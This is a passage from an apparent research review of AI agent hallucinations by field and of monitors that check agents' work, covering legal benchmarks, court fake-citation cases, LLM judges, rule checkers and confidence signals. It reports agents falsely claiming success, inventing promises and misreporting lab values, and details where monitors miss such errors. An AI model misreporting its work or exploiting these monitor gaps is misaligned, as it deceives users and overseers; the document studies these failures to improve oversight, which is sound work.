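Web search helped least in law, probably because the models already knew much of the law involved. It cut Claude's hallucination rate by 56 percentage points on the medical questions but by only 12 on the legal ones, and GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions rose slightly. Many of the legal questions follow the style of bar exams. One asks whether a witness may testify that the defendant had talked of visiting his mother in a distant city, a textbook problem in evidence law. By contrast, half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

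Search removed most citations to sources that didn't exist. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Search reduced misreported content by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two models differed because they chose different sources. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. File formats may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between fields.

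Hallucination rates also change over the course of a conversation. In the three fields with citations, later answers contained more hallucinations, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming the rate fell, because users tended to start with a broad request and then narrow it to a single function. A test of first answers alone would have found different gaps between the fields.

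Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of subject more directly, with 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. Some were about obscure facts and others about things the researchers had made up. The subject made no clear difference. In the arts and research, where Fan and colleagues could compare the two kinds of question, models tended to guess about obscure works that exist and to admit ignorance about invented ones. But each group had only 50 questions, so the margin of error was up to 14 points, and none of the subjects was medicine, law or finance.

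### Which model is best depends on the field

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers more fields but tests models without tools. The benchmark, from the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. Models are instructed in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

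The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so a model that declines every question scores zero. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't get right, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Rankings also varied by field in HalluHard. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had lower hallucination rates than GPT-5.2 in law, medicine and research, but nearly twice the rate in programming. A hospital and a software company could therefore have good reason to choose different models.

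*AA-Omniscience* cannot show which field is hardest. Jackson and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for leading models, so a low average in law might only mean that the legal questions left after filtering were harder. They also rescaled the published scores within each field, which is useful for ranking models but hides any gap between fields.

Models have improved quickly on this test. The best score was 4.8 in November 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. The company then dropped the questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right.

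Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But a low rate doesn't always mean the model is good. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

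### Legal work

*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested leading legal research tools, and some of its questions were later used in HalluHard. Such tools retrieve documents before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

In newer tests, agents produce finished legal work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, across 24 practice areas. In a public example, the agent reads the contracts of a company for sale and reports which ones restrict a change of ownership. Three language models judge the result against a list of criteria. The benchmark also checks each document against the source files for material hallucinations, meaning errors that would mislead a reader on an important point, and gives a task zero if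 it finds any.

| Model, at its highest listed effort | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

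This comes to about 4 material hallucinations over the 120 tasks for Astra for Law and about 200 for Muse Spark. The rate therefore varied more than fiftyfold between models within a single field. Muse Spark also met the largest share of the criteria, so a thorough document can still mislead. Recalling facts and reporting the contents of documents accurately seem to be different abilities, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads on recalled facts in *AA-Omniscience* but had more than ten times as many material hallucinations here as GPT-6.2 Astra.

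GPT-6.2 Astra passed only 15% of the tasks in this test, and it usually failed because it missed at least one criterion on a long list. Most failures in the test aren't hallucinations, and the model averaged about one material hallucination per 17 tasks.

The public evidence about law comes mostly from court cases. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, usually a fake citation. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The count had passed 1,300 by April 2026 (heise online, *AI hallucinations in court*) and 2,000 by mid-November (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations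 Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed and suspected cases in the UK alone.

These counts don't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. The growth may come largely from wider use of AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves, so they are also weak evidence about the agents that law firms use.

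Courts are unusually good at finding hallucinations in legal filings, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and the judge may do so too. A hospital summary has no opposing party with a reason to check it. Law may have the longest public record of hallucinations partly because more people look for them there.

Even so, a quick lookup can miss a fake. In a Hawaii appeal in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan" with volume and page numbers. The case didn't exist, but the numbers led to real cases. A monitor has to check that the name matches the numbers, much as it has to check which company and period a financial figure describes.

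### What causes the differences

How often an agent gives false results depends on how often it fails and how often it answers anyway when it does. In Advani's airline tasks, agents failed 22% of the time and falsely claimed success in 45% of those failures, or 10% of all runs. If agents failed half the tasks in a harder field and the 45% rate stayed the same, they would make false claims in more than a fifth of runs. Agents can therefore seem less honest in one field than in another just because the tasks are harder.

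How often an agent lacks the right result depends first on what it learned in training. Fan and colleagues suggest that the names of papers and software functions appear widely on the web, while details of what a paper found or how a function behaves appear mainly in the full documents. This would explain why models misreport sources more often than they invent them, and why search helped most in medicine and research. Agents should hallucinate more in fields with a lot of obscure or new detail, unless they can look it up.

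Reliability also depends on the tools. Agents choose the wrong tool more often when tools have unfamiliar names, as they may in fields with their own local software. Different fields also tend to use different harnesses (the software around the model), and in *AgenticFinBench* the harness affected the share of unsupported claims more than the model did. A difference in reliability between a hospital's agent and a bank's could therefore come from the harness.

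Whether the agent answers anyway after a failed lookup depends heavily on whether it can tell that something went wrong. In Sethi and colleagues' test of failed lookups, the agent was honest in all 16 business systems when the tool reported an error, so the field made no difference in those cases.

Silent failures may be another matter. When Sethi and colleagues resampled the 16 systems, they got a 95% interval of 8.05% to 20.75% around the average of 14.1%. The width of that interval allows a rough estimate of how much the systems differed:

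- A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so the standard error is about 3.2 points.
- With 16 systems, the standard deviation between them is four times the standard error, or about 13 points.
- With about 43 questions per system, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points.

The standard deviation across the eight types of failure was about 14 points. By this measure, the system mattered nearly as much as the type of failure, which is hard to reconcile with Sethi and colleagues' conclusion that signalling explains almost everything. The estimate assumes that each system contributed a similar number of questions. To find out whether the subject caused the differences, researchers would have to ask each system several styles of question and publish the rates for each.

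An independent check on the result also seems to discourage false claims. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could see whether the phone worked, and agents made fewer false claims. This is unlikely to be because the tasks were easier. Agents failed only 11% of them, half the rate in the other two areas, but Advani found that false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after little exploration, so easier tasks should have led to more false claims.

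Fields differ in how much of an AI's work a machine can check. A program that calls a missing function usually crashes, and the Free Law Project offers tools for checking AI's legal work against court records. But Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. Every case cited in such an argument can be real and correctly quoted, so a lawyer has to read it to find the problem.

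## Monitors that check the record of the agent's work

A simple program can check whether an agent looked up a patient's potassium level before ordering potassium, whereas it takes a lawyer to tell whether a legal argument hurts the client. The trajectory lists every tool call in order, so the program only has to find a lab.search before the medicationrequest.create. Monitors that read the trajectory either apply fixed rules like this one or use a language model as a judge.

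Checking only the outcome of an agent's work misses many violations. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to check how agents had completed customer-service runs that a benchmark had marked as successful. GPT-5 found violations in 27% to 78% of these runs, such as breaking the company's policy or misstating it to the customer. These rates depend on how accurately GPT-5 identifies violations.

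### Rules for a trajectory

A rule for the potassium task might forbid an order unless an earlier search returned a potassium level for the same patient. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. In the rule G(search → F cite), G means "at every point in the run" and F means "then or later", so the rule requires a citation at or after every search. Other rules require a tool call, forbid one or limit how often it occurs.

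A harness can enforce some rules before an error happens. For example, it can block a potassium order if no lab search came first. It can't enforce the citation rule this way, because the agent may add the citation at any point until the run ends. In tests on seven models, blocking a call with a warning but letting the agent repeat it made five follow the rules more closely. Ending the run after repeated violations made three do worse than with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

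Elkoussy and Perez also wrote a grounding rule that requires every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool response. On questions about program code, 20.9% of answers passed the rule, but only 6.4% satisfied a judge that read the same runs. One weakness is that "I couldn't find it" passes automatically because it contains nothing to check. A name or number can also appear in a tool response without supporting what the answer says about it, as with the Take-Two share count that belonged to only one firm in the group.

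A program can also check an agent's work by reading the final state of the application. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computer software, compared this method with a judge that read the agent's actions and reasoning. The program agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95.

### Why sensitivity alone misleads

A judge can catch every error by flagging every run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found that a judge running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs at a simulated refund desk, but also all 100 correct ones.

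Mohammadi made each faulty run by planting one error in a correct run, so the judge's verdicts on the two can be compared. Paired discrimination (Δ) is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything or guesses at random scores about 0. The Llama judge scored −0.01.

The same comparison shows why a monitor that reads only the request and the answer can't detect some errors. Suppose the agent skips the eligibility check but sends the customer exactly the reply it would have sent anyway. The monitor gets identical input for the faulty run and its original, so it is equally likely to flag either, and its expected discrimination is zero. A better model or prompt can't change this, because the monitor needs more evidence, such as the tool calls or the state of the system.

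Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a judge is detecting errors. On four types of error that left the reply unchanged, an answer-only judge running on Qwen2.5 14B flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. But it also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so it was responding to the kind of case rather than the error. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trajectory and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

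### Planted errors in a hospital record system

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri used this design to test judges of clinical agents. Two agents attempted the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and 15 more on replacing potassium and magnesium. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule checker, and added scripted runs where neither agent had produced a suitable one. This gave 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted.

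Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one planted error each, of eight types. Six open models judged the correct runs and the copies separately, at four levels of evidence. These are their average results when told to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
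| The same, plus the server's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When given a more general instruction, the answer-only judges flagged 56% of correct runs and still scored about zero. They did no better when the error changed the answer, presumably because a false potassium level looks as plausible as a true one. Judges that saw only the tool calls still raised many false alarms, since a judge that sees an order for 40 mEq but not the laboratory result can't tell whether the dose is right. Judges that saw the full trajectory achieved a discrimination of 0.75 over all the errors.

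The rule checker and the judges caught different errors. The judges' column shows how often a majority of the six flagged the error after reading the full trajectory:

| Planted error | Copies | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
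| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Even here, sensitivity alone overstates how well the judges perform. On average they flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but their discrimination on missing steps was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals.

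The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the errors but passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a check. It also relies on reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a live request.

The tasks were short, with at most eight rounds, and the record system was simulated. Ghafouri assigned levels of potential harm by rule, without clinician review, and only 12 errors fell in the most harmful category. The judges were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

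Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. At Mohammadi's refund desk, a step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the desk, the same judge caught only 6 of the 13 early stops that the rules had found.

### Errors that judges notice and still pass

Misreported values, such as a potassium level of 3.1 reported as 2.1, were the hardest errors for the clinical judges to detect. Discrimination on these errors was 0.45 when the judges saw the full trajectory and about 0.63 when Ghafouri left out the agent's reasoning. The reasoning may have made the false value more convincing, but Ghafouri didn't test this. Of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, nine included an explanation that mentioned the contradiction between the reported value and the record.

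Mohammadi found something similar with invented promises. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the trajectory mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge judged all six steps correct and passed the run. It caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence about a voucher. In 11 of the 41 it missed, the judge mentioned the promise in its explanation and accepted it.

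A judge that checks the steps may therefore need a separate check of the answer, like the two-stage claim audit in *AgenticFinBench*, but Mohammadi didn't test such a check.

The leniency also extends to errors that nobody planted. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from agents' runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Language models given the same task were biased towards the label "correct" and often confused harmless exploration with error.

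### Facts missing from a clinical note

Judges also struggle when a clinical note leaves something out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fact. In 298 pairs they removed a fact established in the consultation, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. The judges read each note along with the consultation transcript.

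The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, this measure equals 0.5 + Δ/2, so a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to about 0.88. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note had added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had missing facts. When given a single note, as in real use, none of them could detect omissions without too many false alarms.

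Fox and colleagues argue that a judge can check a sentence that invents an allergy but has nothing to check when an allergy is left out. The clinical judges did better with skipped laboratory checks, perhaps because the task instructions included the step to look for, such as ordering potassium if the level is low.

Changing the wording, the form of the answer or the number of votes didn't solve the problem. What helped was to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The researchers did this in two ways:

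| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model calls to list the facts and check them | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note as the multi-call method if each consultation has one note, but it worked only when the model could reason at length. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial note-writing tools, the single prompt caught 58.9% of the omissions graded critical. Both methods miss most omissions overall. The multi-call method misses more, but it identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it quickly.

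### Errors that nobody put in the rubric

A list of criteria only helps a judge find an error if it covers that error. Medical benchmarks often score answers with such a list, called a rubric, which the judge checks item by item. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of many answers to medical questions, then had a model score the original and altered answers with the benchmark's own rubric. They tested written answers rather than agents' runs.

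The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. HealthBench did best, scoring 0.599 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

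The researchers tried two remedies, and both caused false alarms. Adding a criterion for fabricated evidence caught 90.6% of those errors, but the judge often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training ended. Searching for outside evidence on each claim caught about 78% of the planted errors in a sample of tied pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original answers.

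### Combining rules and judges

In the hospital study, either the rule checker or a majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors. The errors that both missed were all misreported values, one of the eight error types. By this count, about a fifth of the 60 misreported values went undetected.

The rules have no fair false-alarm rate to set beside the 97%. Ghafouri kept only correct runs that passed the checker, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on them. Mohammadi's study shows how much this can matter. A rule that required the exact order of steps caught all 50 instances of one error and flagged none of the correct scripted runs. But when a real model ran the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. Most of the flagged runs had escalated a case more than once, though 17 had also skipped the eligibility check.

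Adding more judges helps much less than adding rules. All six clinical judges combined scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one, because they tended to miss the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with a standard formula, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ count as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For nine judges from seven model families, φ was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would give only about 2.6. Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure may differ for agents' runs.

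Asking one judge several times has a similar weakness. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the same model, which tripled the time without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

Medical training did not produce a better judge either. MedGemma scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3, its general-purpose counterpart of the same size. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five judges caught. The rule checker caught all nine. The comparison between MedGemma and Gemma 3 is fairer than the earlier ones between medical and general models because size can't explain the gap, but it covers only one pair.

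### What each field has to supply

Rules work well for errors that a program can find by comparing two entries in the record, such as a patient number in the order that differs from the one in the request. They also work well for missing steps, errors in doses set by a formula, and orders that the agent reported but never placed. They should work for misreported values too, since both numbers are in the record, and the checker did catch twice as many of these errors as the majority of judges.

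Judges are more useful when the monitor has to interpret language or evidence. In PhysicianBench, an agent misread a real renin result and recommended a drug that the patient didn't need. No simple comparison would catch that error, so the judge would have to interpret what the result meant for the diagnosis.

Which errors a rule can catch depends partly on what the field has written down. The clinical checker missed every wrong code, but a rule could catch many of these errors if the hospital supplied a table linking each test and drug to its code. Hospitals would also have to specify which result must come before each order, how old that result may be and how to calculate the dose. MedAgentBench's tasks are unusually easy to check because their requests include much of this information.

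Financial firms would need to record the company, period, unit and accounting concept behind each figure in machine-readable form. In law, programs can already check citations against court records. In customer service, Mohammadi needed only a written refund procedure to write eight rules.

The software can also make rules easier to write, as the status line for failed lookups does. But experts in the field still have to write and update the rules. Elkoussy and Perez didn't test what happens when experts get a rule wrong.

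## Monitors that use the agent's own confidence

Other warning signs come from the model itself and need no field-specific rules. If the potassium agent reports 3.1 on one attempt and 2.1 on the next, at least one value is wrong, and a monitor can detect this just by comparing them. Researchers usually test whether such signs predict wrong answers or failed tasks, which can have causes other than hallucination.

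### Four kinds of signal

In the simplest method, the harness prompts the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each tool call or answer is to be right. This works with any model and adds a few words to the output.

A monitor can also use the probability that the model assigned to each token in its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers get lower products, so many monitors use the geometric mean instead, here 0.71. A low score doesn't always mean that the answer is doubtful, since the probability may have been split among several ways to phrase the same fact.

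Comparing the meanings of repeated answers avoids that problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measured how widely the answers spread across groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and the semantic entropy is:

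H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model answers the same question three times, with "3.1", "The potassium is 3.1 mEq/L" and "2.1". The first two answers mean the same, so the two meanings have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is H = −(2/3 ln 2/3 + 1/3 ln 1/3), or about 0.64. It would be 0 if all three answers meant the same and about 1.10 if all three had different meanings.

With ten answers per question, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. It works on arbitrary errors, as when a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, but it misses errors that the model makes every time. If the server returns another patient's result, all the answers will agree on the wrong number.

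The last signal comes from probes, which read the model's internal activations. The four signals differ in what they need and when they are available:

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Available before an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Any model | A few words, or one more model call | Yes |
| Token probabilities | A model that exposes them | Almost none | Yes |
| Repeated answers | Any model | Several more answers or whole runs | Only if the model repeats just the next step |
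| Probe | Internal activations and labelled examples | Training, then very little per call | Yes |

Repeating whole runs is also risky when the agent can change things. Three repeats of the potassium task would place three more orders, unless the agent worked on a copy of the hospital's system.

### Stated confidence is usually too high

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Newer models have the same problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs gave a numerical confidence for 167 wrong answers, and it was 80 or higher for 120 of them. Under a revised scoring that marked fewer answers wrong, the share at 80 or higher fell to about half.

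An agent's stated confidence depends on how the harness prompts for it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that when a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 80% of the time on a numerical scale but only 14% of the time in words. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work.

An agent's stated confidence can be useful even if it is inflated, as long as it is higher for good runs than for bad ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can be used to rank runs but should not be read as a probability unless it is adjusted against real outcomes.

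### How uncertainty builds up over a run

A chatbot's confidence applies to one answer, but an agent can be uncertain at several points in a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) matches different sources of uncertainty to different remedies. If the user's request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what it means. If the model lacks a fact, the agent should look it up. If a tool returns a doubtful result, the agent should repeat the query or check another source. A single confidence score doesn't show which of these remedies the agent needs.

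Early mistakes also affect later steps, so a monitor can't simply multiply the confidence scores for each step to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose one coin toss decides both steps of a task. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so a score of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

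Lin, Lan and colleagues also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

### Confidence before and after the last step

A monitor would be most useful if it could stop a failing run early. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research 646 difficult questions, eight times each, and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the four token-probability measures exceeded 0.60. The models' average confidence at that point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

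The researchers attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when it opened the right man's page. The earlier ratings applied to searches it had since abandoned. On the benchmark this question came from, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction.

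Early confidence was more useful in coding tasks, where three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that agents change direction less often in these tasks because their earlier commands have already altered the files. Agents that place medical orders also change the system they work in, so their early confidence might be more informative too, but the study didn't test this.

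Flagging every research run with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the alarms were correct. About 62% of the runs failed, so the share of correct alarms would be lower in a field where failures are rarer. For the same number of steps, restarting the flagged runs produced more correct answers than pausing mid-run to reflect. But these agents only searched and read, so restarting them carried no risk of placing duplicate orders.

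### Learning from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, combined token probabilities from every step. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), turns each run into 48 numbers of four kinds:

- Dynamics: how confidence changes from one step to the next.
- Stability: how much it varies within a step.
- Position: its values at the first and last steps.
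- Structure: the number of steps and their length.

HTC multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. It learns the weights from runs that a judge has labelled as successes or failures. On one question set, HTC trained on 100 to 400 labelled runs outperformed larger neural networks, which tended to overfit. A reduced version drops the numbers that contribute little to the prediction.

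The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks. These are the results of the reduced version on three of them, where the gap is the average difference between predicted and actual success, in percentage points:

| Question set | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, HTC | Gap, stated confidence | Gap, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.655 | 0.752 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.593 | 0.706 | 45.4 | 10.2 |
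| HLE (expert questions) | 0.614 | 0.644 | 65.6 | 3.1 |

On HLE, HTC nearly eliminated the gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, but it only slightly improved at telling right answers from wrong ones. The agents got most of those questions wrong, so a monitor that gave every run the same low probability of being right would also have a small gap, but it wouldn't help choose which runs to check.

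On GPQA, which needs long chains of reasoning, the most informative numbers came mostly from the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they were spread more evenly across steps. HTC scores a run only after it ends, so in this form it can hold back an answer but can't stop the agent from placing an order during the run.

### Comparing the signals on the same tasks

The question sets above mostly have short answers. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) instead compared signals on 478 tasks in which agents used tools over several turns. The tasks included airline, retail and telecom customer service from tau2-bench, the benchmark that Advani used to study false success. Five models each did every task once for scoring and three more times to measure agreement.

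| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and six small comparisons | 0.603 |
| Agreement between outcomes, according to a judge | Three runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

These averages use the best variant of each signal for each model and set of tasks, which favours signals with many variants. Token probabilities had the most variants and still did poorly. Agreement between actions had four variants, while the judge's comparison had only one, so the small difference between them doesn't show that comparing actions works better. Self-assessment came close to both without any extra runs, which makes it the most practical choice for most uses.

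None of the signals worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging one token-probability score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73. Using only the first step gave 0.23, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. HTC might avoid this problem because it learns how to weight the steps, but Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test it.

Agreement between runs can also mislead when an agent usually fails. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and the judge's comparison had an AUROC of 0.34 on those tasks. Most of the comparisons were between two failed runs, and runs that fail in the same way agree with each other.

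All these scores describe finished runs. In a separate test on the airline tasks, the researchers kept the conversation fixed and had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly generate only its next action, as a monitor could do before the agent acts. The AUROC was at most 0.588.

### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

The type of tool may also affect how overconfident an agent is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, general-knowledge questions in three set-ups: without tools, with a search tool, and with the search tool after being trained to use it. They did the same for mathematics with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. They compared the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

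| Question set | Tool | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The researchers' explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. This fits the pattern of silent failures that Sethi and colleagues found.

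The evidence for a general rule is limited. The pilot used only one 3-billion-parameter model, and the subject changed along with the tool. About two-thirds of the rise on Natural Questions came from training rather than from adding the tool. Even with the code interpreter, the model was far too confident, with confidence of 87% or more in wrong mathematics answers.

Still, the result is a warning for law and for the parts of medicine and finance that depend on finding the right document. A search that returns the wrong company's filing produces no error message, and the agent may become more confident because it found a filing. Running the figures through a program won't reveal the mistake if the program accepts them. A firm should therefore check the agent's stated confidence separately for tasks that rely on search and those that rely on calculation.

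The effect of search may also vary by subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, search helped in economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology. The paper also cites a study in which search improved calibration on general questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues also tried to remove the overconfidence through training. Agents often learn by trial and error from a reward, and a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right doesn't penalize overconfidence. An earlier method gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that number and the agent's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. But right and wrong answers both score 0 when the stated confidence is 0, so a model can learn to give wrong answers with low stated confidence.

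The new reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- Right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- Wrong answer: −β₂q²

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If both constants are 1, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 1.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. When the constants are equal and an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so overstating confidence does not increase it.

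On Natural Questions, the earlier reward cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 53 points to 9, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The new reward cut the gap only to 30 points, but accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%. The AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every answer. On AIME 2024, the gap fell from 69 points to 57, which is still too large to rely on the stated confidence.

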